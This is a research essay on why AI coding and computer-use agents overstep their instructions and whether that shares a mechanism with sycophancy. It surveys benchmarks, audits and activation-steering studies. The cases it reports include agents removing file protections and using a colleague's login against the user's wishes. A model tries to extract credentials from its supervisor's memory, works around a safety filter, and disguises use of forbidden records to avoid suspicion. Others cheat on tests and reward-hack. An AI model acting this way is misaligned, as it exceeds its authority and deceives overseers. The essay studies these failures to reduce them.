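Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found a similar overall rate but almost no difference between frameworks. The researchers, mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in fields such as travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they wrote down the instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions were out of bounds. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, ran every task in three frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

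The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. Average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across frameworks and from 15.4% to 23.7% across models. OpenHands was again among the frameworks, and its 18.1% was only slightly below the others. All three frameworks had the same task-specific tools and a way to contact a simulated user, and none blocked the forbidden actions. Differences between frameworks may shrink when researchers equalise these conditions, though the models and tasks also differed from those in the other two benchmarks.

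The 19.2% figure is close to *SNARE*'s 19.51% only by coincidence, since the two benchmarks count different things. Neither figure means that one in five everyday requests goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which agents had already overstepped and built some source of pressure into every task.

Some of their results fit misjudged scope better than a drive to finish. Every task could be completed without overstepping, and agents overstepped in 19.1% of runs where they completed the task and 19.7% of runs where they didn't. A completion reward should encourage overreach mainly where permitted routes fail, so it doesn't easily explain these cases. However, some tasks made the permitted route longer than a forbidden shortcut, and an agent trained to finish quickly might take the shortcut.

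Agents also overstepped when no attacker had misled them. In each of 87 pairs of tasks, one version contained malicious text planted by an outsider, and the other contained an ordinary source of pressure. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious text and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressure. The ordinary pressures included vague scope, a tempting item next to the one the user had asked about, and an old instruction that no longer applied. Without separate rates for each, the comparison can't show how much vagueness contributed.

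Thinking longer made no overall difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. Carelessness should decrease with more thought, so it probably isn't the main cause. Missing information could still be the main cause, because more thought doesn't reveal a preference the user never stated.

Asking the user can reveal an unclear limit. Agents that contacted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The published timings suggest that this comparison understates how well agents behave after asking. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, the agent overstepped before asking its first question. Excluding those leaves 2,034 runs in which the agent asked before overstepping at all, and it later overstepped in 99 of them, or about 5%.

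This is weaker evidence for the view than it appears. An agent that oversteps out of ignorance should stop once it learns the limit, but the 5% figure makes asking look too effective. Agents that overstepped early had no chance to ask first, so the figure leaves out many of the worst runs. More cautious agents may also ask more often. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against treating their comparison as proof that asking helps.

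Some oversteps in the same experiment don't look like attempts to interpret a request. A user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to look in its workspace for a quarterly target, but it searched the user's home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there. It was still exploring when it ran out of steps.

### Continuing real coding sessions

Lim and Neo's 900 audits are closer to everyday use because each one continues a real session. The model that played the user and the computer had instructions not to push the agent towards misbehaviour. Each audit lasted at most three exchanges.

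This method makes the audits hard to recognise as tests, which matters because an agent that suspects a test may behave better. Lim and Neo had a judging model compare transcripts with real sessions and choose the one that looked more real. It chose the audits 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the real sessions they continued and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. In five of the 900 audits, the agent showed possible signs of suspecting that its surroundings were artificial, but it never said outright that it was being tested.

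| Scenario | Audits with the behaviour, by model | Agreement between the judging model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| The file the agent needs is locked | 87–94% | 8 of 8, with two too unclear to decide |
| The user's login fails and a colleague's is nearby | 1–6% | 10 of 10 |
| The user only asks questions, and the agent edits files | 6–31% | 7 of 10 |

The judges agreed only weakly on questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.44 for this scenario and 1 for the other two. All three disagreements were over changes to comments or notes, so even careful readers who can see what an agent did may disagree about the scope of a question.

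The contrast between the locked file and the colleague's login supports the view that agents respond to how clear a limit is. Bypassing either one would let the agent finish its task, so if agents simply wanted to finish, they should bypass both at high rates. But a file can be read-only by accident, while a colleague's login plainly belongs to someone else. In the locked-file audits, the models often treated the error as something to repair. A second judging prompt, used to score how far each agent had gone beyond its mandate on a scale from 1 to 10, gave these audits average scores of only about 1.8, so most of the bypasses were minor by that standard.

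The login figure is probably too low, however, because Lim and Neo found that in some of these audits the agent never did anything that would have revealed the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse it. Some of the agents that did use the login seem to have seen the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that "switching accounts might be risky", and then switched accounts. When the user objected that the work now appeared under the colleague's name and asked whether the agent could withdraw it, the agent used the colleague's account again to do so, even though the user had already said they didn't want it using that account.

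### Guessing at wishes and removing restrictions

Editing files in reply to a question looks much more like guessing at the user's wishes than bypassing a lock does. In one audit, the user asked Kimi K3 whether there was a better way to handle some software builds. The model reasoned that "this is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and eventually edited the file, even though it had considered the correct reading. The agents had standing instructions to make the smallest change that would meet the user's request, but these don't settle whether a question calls for any change.

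A wish to please could also affect such guesses. Another user asked Kimi K3 why it had made a design choice and whether this would cause a duplicate task. It replied that the user was right on both counts, edited three files and made a further change that nobody had requested. A sycophantic chatbot might give in to implied criticism in much the same way, but this agent also changed the code. The audits can't show whether the agent was trying to please the user or had misread the request, because either would lead it to treat a complaint as an order.

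A bypassed restriction is harder to explain as a bid for approval when the agent doesn't draw attention to it. In the locked-file audit where GPT-5.6 Terra got its highest overreach score, the model found that somebody had deliberately protected the file. It removed the protection without asking the user and described this in its running commentary as a routine repair. It then worked through about 60 more messages without restoring the protection or mentioning it again. If the model had expected the user to admire the bypass, it would probably have brought it up again.

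Approval could still be a cause, since raters who see only the finished work may reward the bypass. The agent's silence is evidence only against the idea that it meant the bypass to please. This is also a single case, and Lim and Neo don't report how often agents told the user that they had removed a lock.

### The written-rule test

An agent that removes a lock may have mistaken it for a fault, or may have recognized it as a restriction and ignored it. Lim and Neo tested this by repeating the locked-file scenario with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. They used the same 100 sessions, so the results are directly comparable.

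Without the rule, all three models tried to get around the lock in about nine out of ten audits. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, and Kimi K3 tried in 13 of 100 audits. Because the samples are small, the true rate could be as high as about 4% for the first two models and anywhere from roughly 8% to 21% for Kimi K3. Even so, the rule prevented most attempts in every model.

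This is the best evidence that unclear limits explain overreach. The file was just as locked as before, and the task still required changing it. If Terra and DeepSeek would finish a task regardless of limits, an unenforced rule shouldn't have stopped them. But the result doesn't rule out pressure to finish. They may have learned both to finish tasks and to obey explicit rules, with the first habit prevailing until somebody states a rule. Similarly, when Anthropic replayed its cybersecurity incidents, a notice prohibiting access sharply reduced the attacks.

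Kimi K3's 13 cases need another explanation. In one, the model acknowledged that the rule was "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it needed to work around the rule, so it can't have mistaken the lock for a fault. Moonshot AI's explanation, that training on long tasks made the model too proactive, would fit this case better than unclear limits do.

At least one of the 13 was milder. The model first tried to make the file writable, then reread the rule and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit instead. It had known the rule from the start but apparently acted out of habit before applying it. Kimi K3's average score for overreach rose slightly with the rule in place, from 1.78 to 1.89, even though it bypassed the lock far less often. This is probably because breaking a written rule counts as worse than misreading a lock.

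Rules don't always work this well in practice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agents often broke constraints that developers had stated. The audits tested a single rule, worded to fit the exact obstacle, in sessions that ended after a few exchanges. Developers' own rules may be vaguer, and an agent may be hours into its work when one becomes relevant. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder had much less effect when it came three turns earlier.

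### What a permission prompt can explain

The main objection to blaming permissive software is that a permission prompt can block an action but doesn't remove the agent's inclination to take it. Suppose an agent proposes something out of scope in 20% of its tasks. Without prompts, all of these actions go ahead, and its overreach rate is 20%. If prompts are added and the user refuses every such action, the rate falls to zero, although the agent is just as overeager. Permissive software can therefore explain why an overstep took effect, but not why the agent attempted it.

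Permission prompts may not block much overreach, either. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic wrote that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement that it has changed this default for several subscription plans, reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. If they approved out-of-scope proposals at the same rate, prompts would lower the overreach rate in the example only from 20% to 19.4%. The effect could be much larger, because most prompts concern routine commands and users may refuse mainly the worst proposals.

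Comparisons between models show that a model's inclination matters. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code, and MiniMax M2.7 in 11.8%. Both models had the same framework and permissions, and nobody was approving or refusing their actions, so permissiveness can't explain the difference.

But the objection doesn't explain the low rates in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues had turned off confirmations, so the rates can't have been low just because a person refused the agent's proposals. The framework must have changed what the models tried to do or led them to stop sooner, so frameworks can apparently influence an agent's behaviour as well as block its actions. A better experiment would keep the model and tools fixed, change only the standing instructions or only the permission prompts, and count the actions an agent proposes separately from those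 it carries out.

### Why the guesses might lean towards doing more

Unclear limits explain why an agent misjudges scope, but not why it would overstep more often than it falls short. An agent that was merely unsure whether "can we fix that?" is an order would sometimes edit when the user wanted an answer, and sometimes answer when the user wanted an edit. If most of its mistakes are towards action, something besides unclear limits must be biasing its guesses.

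The benchmarks here can't measure whether agents do too much more often than too little, because they count only oversteps. In Pei and colleagues' study of proactive assistants, annotators judged both kinds of mistake and marked excessive help about twice as often as insufficient help. That suggests a tendency to do too much, but those assistants were choosing whether to offer help nobody had requested, which may itself encourage excess.

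Training could bias an agent toward overreach without making it disregard limits. In the backup example, the agent should ask when an interruption loses less than half a point. If training penalises questions, the agent will act as though interruptions lost more than they do, and it will delete more files on a guess. Raters who like extra work could have a similar effect by making a wrong addition seem minor. In both cases the agent is unsure because the request is unclear, and the training reward determines how it resolves that doubt.

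Adding one scenario to Lim and Neo's method could test whether agents are biased toward editing. Half the users would ask questions and want only answers, while the other half would phrase requests for edits as questions, and the earlier conversation would make clear which they meant. Equal error rates in the two halves would suggest that agents were misreading the users. If agents wrongly made edits far more often than they failed to make requested ones, unclear wording alone would not explain the difference.

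## Whether the two behaviours share internal mechanisms and vary together across models

If one internal mechanism produces both sycophancy and overeagerness, steering a model away from sycophancy should also make it less overeager, and more sycophantic models should tend to be more overeager. Researchers have steered sycophancy in conversation and destructive actions in coding agents, but in separate experiments, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect.

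### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues found, in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, that sycophancy probably doesn't have the single mechanism the test assumes. They gave models arithmetic problems and simple factual questions along with a user's guess, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They counted repeating a wrong guess as sycophantic agreement and repeating a right guess as genuine agreement. Some responses also praised the user lavishly. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer.

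They found a direction for each behaviour by comparing average activations:

w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction as it wrote:

new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α should make the behaviour more common, and a negative α should make it rarer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model represented agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, even though both produce the same kind of reply. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in all layers.

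Steering gave a similar result in three models. Each cell in the table shows the change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points averaged over layers, with the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
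| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation is clear but not complete. In Llama, steering praise changed agreement about as much as steering agreement did, although it changed praise five times as much as it changed agreement. The behaviours were also harder to separate in realistic conversations. When a user repeatedly pressed a false belief, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, while steering it towards genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the two directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation respectively.

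The claim that overeagerness has "the same mechanism as sycophancy" is therefore too vague to test. The mechanism could be whatever makes a model accept a false claim, whatever makes it flatter, or the source of another behaviour in Ye and colleagues' taxonomy, such as emotional validation, which this experiment didn't cover. An agent that keeps refactoring because the user keeps asking might share a mechanism with sycophantic agreement. An agent that adds a settings page to impress the user seems closer to sycophantic praise, and one that removes a file lock doesn't obviously resemble either.

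The split between genuine and sycophantic agreement raises the question of whether models also distinguish useful initiative from overreach internally. These can look alike too, since both may involve editing a file that the user never mentioned. If a model does distinguish them, a developer might be able to suppress overreach without reducing useful initiative.

Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction learned from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mixture. This could mislead researchers who study agents. Steering with a broad sycophancy direction might reduce overreach only because the examples used to learn it also contained some general readiness to comply.

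### What was active when Mythos Preview overstepped

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview examines what happens inside a model when it takes overly aggressive actions. The researchers studied early versions of the model, which took these actions more often than the final one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often label, such as "security bypass". They also trained a model to describe activations in words, although those descriptions can include invented details.

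In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature. The model replied that it lacked the credentials. The user answered, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. During the search, features for security risks and unsafe code were active, as were features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and discovering a reward. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, shows internal awareness that its reckless actions are transgressive.

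If sycophancy contributes to models bypassing limits, it should show up in a case like this one. The model had stopped at the right point and started again only after the user objected, much as a chatbot abandons a correct answer when challenged. Anthropic reports no feature for agreement or approval in this session, but doesn't say whether it looked for one.

In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbal descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. This looks more like a misjudgement about what the rule covered than a wish to please.

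Anthropic then tried to change such behaviour by steering. It had the model continue real coding sessions from just before it had done something destructive without authorisation. Out of a large panel of candidates, three groups of directions reliably changed how often it acted destructively:

- Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often.
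- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made it deliberate more and act destructively less often.
- Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the same effect as the negative emotions.

Unsteered sessions showed a matching pattern. Positive-emotion directions were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, and directions for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active.

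None of the three groups resembles approval-seeking. However, Anthropic chose candidates that it expected to matter and did not publish the full list, so a sycophancy direction may have been tested and had no effect, or may not have been tested at all. The results point more directly to a lack of deliberation. This can be true alongside Zhang, Li and colleagues' finding that agents overstepped equally often at low and high reasoning effort, because an agent can reason at length about its task and still not stop to think just before it deletes something.

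The closest the model came to showing concern for other people's opinion was in a rare cover-up. An early version saw the answer to its task in records that its instructions had put off limits. It submitted the answer but widened the margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. This suggests that the model took account of how its work would look. But it was hiding a violation that had already happened, and the search that exposed the answer seems to have been an accident.

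Steering can also have confusing effects. When Anthropic strengthened the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the credentials case, the model searched for credentials less, often because it refused to go on. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. An experimenter who tried only one strength could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what a feature does.

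Anthropic largely could not explain why post-training made Mythos Preview more overeager. Emotion directions were about equally active in the raw model and the final one. Directions for careful personalities became more active, which on its own should have made the model more cautious. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a more active feature did not reliably mean more of the behaviour. Anthropic could have missed a general drive for approval, but it found no positive evidence of one.

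### Emotion directions and sycophancy

The result about positive emotions is more interesting in light of *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), an Anthropic study of another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

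Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user claimed to paint future events. The unsteered model politely suggested that the matches between the paintings and later events were coincidences. When steered towards "loving", the model told the user that they might be painting with extraordinary intuition.

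Reward hacking responded differently to steering. In one coding task, the tests required the program to add up 100,000 numbers faster than an honest solution could. The model could pass by noticing that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and using a shortcut that would give wrong totals for other lists. It used the shortcut 30% of the time without steering, always when moderately steered towards "desperate", and never when steered away from it. Across all the coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% between the weakest and strongest "desperate" settings. For "calm", it fell from about 65% to 10%.

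The two Anthropic investigations can be compared only roughly, because they used different models, tasks and emotion words.

| Steering towards | Sycophancy in Sonnet 4.5 | Reward hacking in Sonnet 4.5 | Destructive actions in Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, peaceful or relaxed | More | Less | More |
| Desperate, frustrated or paranoid | Mixed | More | Less |

The first row is the best internal evidence for a link between sycophancy and overreach. Directions for similar emotions made one model more sycophantic and another more destructive. This doesn't show that the second model was trying to please anyone. A model that scrutinises less could accept both a user's false claim and its own risky plan without seeking approval. Anthropic's finding that positive emotions reduced deliberation fits this explanation, though Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether reduced deliberation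 also caused the sycophancy.

The table also fits poorly with the view that a drive to finish tasks explains everything. Reward hacking and destructive actions can both help an agent get past an obstacle, yet emotion steering affected them in opposite ways. Desperation may push a model towards any solution that passes, while frustration with a risky command may make it stop and reconsider.

Steering a model along one internal direction can change two behaviours even if neither is a form of the other. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) learned two steering axes from 211,000 emotion-labelled texts, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense it is. Steering along these axes shifted both sycophancy and refusals, but few people would call refusing a request a kind of sycophancy.

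Steering results may not transfer between models either. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the emotion study on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the results met 9 of 11 criteria for a successful reproduction. However, the effects of steering on behaviour differed notably from those in Sonnet 4.5. Hong did not repeat the sycophancy experiments.

The emotion words are only labels for directions learned from stories about people. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even their term "functional emotions", partly because the directions change the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. The steering results don't depend on how this dispute is resolved.

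Destructive actions are also an imperfect proxy for overeagerness, since post-training increased one and reduced the other in Mythos Preview. An activation direction that makes an agent more likely to delete files may have no effect on whether it adds an unrequested settings page.

### Comparing scores across models

Anthropic's automated audits should be a good source for comparing the two behaviours. In each audit, an investigator model puts the new model through simulated scenarios, and a judging model scores the transcripts on several dozen measures. These include sycophancy (unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas) and reckless tool use (consequential actions that go beyond the request and could have hard-to-reverse side effects).

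Scores from different audits aren't on quite the same scale, though. Anthropic used about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview and about 1,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, with different investigator models. Some scenarios also continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had acted recklessly, which Anthropic thinks could slightly favour models whose sessions weren't used. The sycophancy score also combines praise with validation of bad ideas, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that these may not vary together.

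Comparisons within a single system card are safer. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes computer tasks that researchers made impossible, such as forwarding an email that wasn't in the inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the missing email itself, using invented information, and sent it. It took unapproved workarounds like this more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. Yet its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to its predecessor Opus 4.5's.

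Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to be more sycophantic than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had both models continue conversations in which older Claude models had reversed their position as soon as the user disagreed, or had overpraised the user's work. The two models repeated these faults at similar rates. In coding tests where the user suggested a plausible but wrong cause for a failure, Opus 4.6 was more likely than Opus 4.5 to investigate for itself. If overeagerness and sycophancy depended mainly on one mechanism, the clear rise in overeagerness should have come with at least some rise in sycophancy. However, this is only one pair of models, and Anthropic had not fully validated its method for judging the continued conversations.

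The same card gives comparable figures for cheating on impossible coding tasks.

| Model | Cheated without special instructions | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

Opus 4.6 cheated somewhat less than Opus 4.5 on these tasks but was more overeager when operating a computer through its screen. The two behaviours changed in opposite directions even though both are ways of forcing a result on an impossible task. A single score for overeagerness could therefore obscure as much variation between behaviours as a single score for sycophancy.

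The relationship between the two behaviours was no simpler in later models. Mythos Preview was less overeager than Opus 4.6 in an updated version of the computer-use test, and it improved on nearly all of Anthropic's alignment measures. Opus 4.8 was less overeager on that test than any earlier Claude model, but its pilot users reported mild sycophancy and complained that it stopped early and asked unnecessary questions. Anthropic notes that some of this feedback did not match its own measurements, so the complaints don't establish that sycophancy rose.

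A few models from one developer can't establish a correlation. If reliable scores for four models showed a correlation of 0.5 between sycophancy and overeagerness, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.89 to 0.99 by the usual approximation. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the interval would just include zero. With 30 independent models, the interval around 0.5 would run from about 0.17 to 0.73.

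Successive Claude models are also far from independent. They probably share much of their training, and Anthropic tries to reduce both faults in each new one, so both scores could fall together just because the company got better at reducing faults. A model in which one fault increases and the other doesn't, such as Opus 4.6, is more informative than several in which both decrease.

Comparing models from different developers would help show whether the two behaviours vary together, but the available tests usually measure only one of them. Petri, an open-source version of Anthropic's audit, scores models from several developers on sycophancy, but the six measures Anthropic reports from it don't include overeagerness. Lim and Neo compared overeagerness in models from three developers but did not measure sycophancy. The refactoring study found that models differed greatly in how much code they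 rewrote, but it did not test whether those models were also sycophantic in conversation.

It would be better to measure both behaviours in many versions of one model from different stages of its training, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking. If sycophancy and overeagerness rose and fell at the same stages, the pattern would be harder to attribute to differences between products. A single training stage could still change both through separate mechanisms, so steering would still be necessary to test whether they share one.

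### The missing experiment

None of these studies steered a model along a sycophancy direction and counted its out-of-scope actions. A researcher could do this with a capable open-weight model, such as GLM-4.6. They would first find separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and remove from each whatever it shares with the other two. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this in Qwen3-30B and could still steer each behaviour selectively.

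The model would then attempt Qu and colleagues' 500 harmless tasks with each direction strengthened, weakened and left unchanged. With 500 runs in each condition, a drop from GLM-4.6's original 12.8% in Claude Code to about 8.5% would be distinguishable from chance. The researcher would need to count unrequested additions and bypassed limits separately, since sycophancy might contribute to only one.

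The experiment would need several controls. Strong steering can make a model incoherent, and an agent that can't complete its task may overstep less only because it does less, so the experiment would have to check that the completion rate doesn't fall. Steering with a random direction of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the result. Testing a range of strengths would help catch cases like the "unsafe and risky code" feature, where strengthening and weakening both reduced the behaviour.

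The reverse experiment would be just as useful. A researcher could collect pairs of continuations from the same point in a task, one that exceeds the task's scope and one that stays within it, and learn an overreach direction from the difference. If weakening that direction also made the model less likely to accept a user's false claims in ordinary conversation, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

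A similar method could test the view that agents are trying to look successful to a grader. Anthropic has steered Mythos 5 against its internal awareness of graders and reports that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Counting out-of-scope actions under the same steering would show whether that awareness also contributes to overreach.

If weakening sycophantic agreement reduced overreach while the agent still finished its tasks, and steering along a random direction did not, overeagerness would be at least partly sycophantic in the strong sense. If only a broad sycophancy direction reduced overreach, the cause might be a general readiness to comply. If neither direction had any effect, a shared mechanism would look unlikely, though there could still be one that adding a single direction doesn't capture.

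## Which changes to training and instructions each view predicts will work

The four views attribute overreach to different causes, so they should differ on which remedies would reduce it. The table gives each view's predictions as if the other three causes had no effect. In the fifth row, "better checking" means a grader that catches gaps and false claims in finished work but doesn't penalize overreach.

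| Remedy | Sycophancy in actions | Rewards for finishing | Seeking to look successful | Unclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophantic agreement | Additions fall most | No change | Little change | No change |
| Preference judgments that penalise unrequested work | Additions fall | Additions fall, bypasses don't | Visible additions fall | Additions fall |
| Completion rewards that charge for side effects | Whatever is charged for falls | Whatever is charged for falls | Whatever the grader can detect falls | Whatever is charged for falls |
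| Reward for asking or stopping | Bypasses may fall, additions don't | Bypasses fall | Bypasses fall if stopping scores well | Both fall where the agent is unsure |
| Better checking of finished work | No change | No change, or bypasses rise | Showy additions fall | No change |
| Explicit limits | Both fall if the user seems to care | Little change unless something enforces them | Both fall if the grader seems to check | Both fall |

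On the completion view, better checking could make bypasses more common, because a stricter test makes permitted routes fail more often, and the agent gains from a bypass when those routes fail. Preference judgments would help even if unclear limits were the whole problem, since they would teach the agent what users usually don't want. An agent that aims to please would obey a limit its user clearly cares about, so adding explicit limits isn't an easy way to tell sycophancy from misunderstanding.

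### Training against sycophantic agreement

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested a simple form of this remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They used public language datasets to build examples in which a user's stated opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, then briefly trained versions of Google's PaLM model on them. They left out claims that the model couldn't already judge, because those examples can't teach it to put the truth ahead of the user's opinion. After this training, the models repeated users' opinions less often on new prompts. The experiment measured only answers to questions, not actions.

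Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later looked for the fault in the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, they tested five public reward models on questions where each model had scored the right answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. A language model trained on those scores would be rewarded for agreeing with a user's errors, even on questions where the reward model had favored the right answer before the suggestion was added.

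Fein and colleagues did not add a penalty for agreement. They tried to delete the bias from the reward model's activations:

new activation = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the original activation and p is the unwanted trait's direction, scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

This worked fairly well for length. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. But Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without some trade-off, such as also losing agreement with users who were right. They concluded that the reward models' activations mix agreement with useful signals.

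A reward model's preference for extra work could resemble its preference for length or its preference for agreement. If it is like the preference for length, developers could remove it with little loss of useful behavior. If it is like the preference for agreement, removing it would also remove some useful initiative, such as fixing a second bug that would have broken the first fix. Fein and colleagues scored written answers and did not measure overreach, so their results can't show which it resembles more.

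Changing the reward, the most important remedy on the sycophancy view, is therefore untested on agent overeagerness. Even on its intended target, its effect can be small, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with rubrics.

### Asking raters to mark down extra work

Preference judgments can penalise additions only if raters notice and dislike them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, offer some evidence that developers do. They studied over-editing, in which a model fixes a bug but changes more code than the fix needs. They broke 400 working Python functions in one or two places each, so they knew the smallest repair in advance.

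Three experienced developers then compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing where the repairs came from. Both repairs in each pair were to the same function and passed the tests. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the developers found the repair with less excess editing easier to review. But they were looking at the code and were asked about reviewing it, unlike raters who see only a finished page.

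Raters can also overcorrect. The developers of several newer reward models curated their data to remove a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models are now biased toward short answers and can score a short wrong answer above a long right one. If raters marked down every addition, their data might similarly teach an agent to deliver a minimal fix that leaves out something the user needed.

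### Charging for extra edits

Developers can also include the penalty in a completion reward. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a one-line change was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types and resampled a curve. Among 530 heavily over-edited repairs from five leading models, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% reworked the computation, and 24% added features such as plots or reporting.

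Those additions could have several causes. Extra checks might be a hedge against hidden tests, while plots look more like an attempt to impress.

To train against over-editing, Zhu and colleagues measured edits in tokens, the small pieces of code that a program reads, as a share of the function's length:

excess = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest fix

A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a repair that failed scored −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one.

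They used this reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and compared it with simpler rewards. The results below are for kinds of bug that did not appear in training.

| Reward | Repairs that passed | Average excess in passing repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The combined reward left about a quarter as much excess as the test reward alone, and slightly more repairs worked. The "small edits only" result looks surprisingly good because Zhu and colleagues built the tasks so that the smallest real repair is also the correct one. The effect carried over to real bugs in Java, a language the training hadn't used, where the average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The share of bugs fixed fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

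A model trained to make small edits can do well on the kinds of bug it saw in training but get worse at other work, depending on how it was trained. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to imitate the smallest fixes instead of rewarding it for finding them, it repaired 93.2% of the familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of the new ones. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, while the model trained with the combined reward scored 33.2%.

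These results give the completion view only limited support. They show that a model rewarded for passing tests still over-edits a lot, but comparing two rewards can't show whether that reward caused the over-editing. If the model had learned the habit in earlier preference training, the results would look the same. Each task was also limited to repairing one function, so the experiment measured only a narrow kind of unrequested addition. The model had no chance to bypass limits, for example by removing a file lock or using a colleague's login.

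### Why a working penalty doesn't identify the cause

A penalty on extra edits should work whichever view is right. Shapira and colleagues' approximation depends on how much reward a behaviour gains, but not on why. Suppose extra edits gain an agent 0.05 points because raters like them. A penalty of 0.2 turns that gain into a loss of 0.15. If the edits gained 0.05 because they sometimes satisfied a hidden test, the penalty would produce the same loss, and the edits would become rarer at the same rate.

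In a second experiment, a penalty worked against edits whose cause may lie outside all four views. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write Rust functions and then edit their own and one another's. Four of the five tended to change other models' code more than their own. This held in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only seven were statistically significant. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" while making an unrelated change to a Qwen model's code.

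Renaming a variable doesn't help the code pass a test, and few users would admire the change. The most likely explanation is that the model was rewriting unfamiliar code in its own style.

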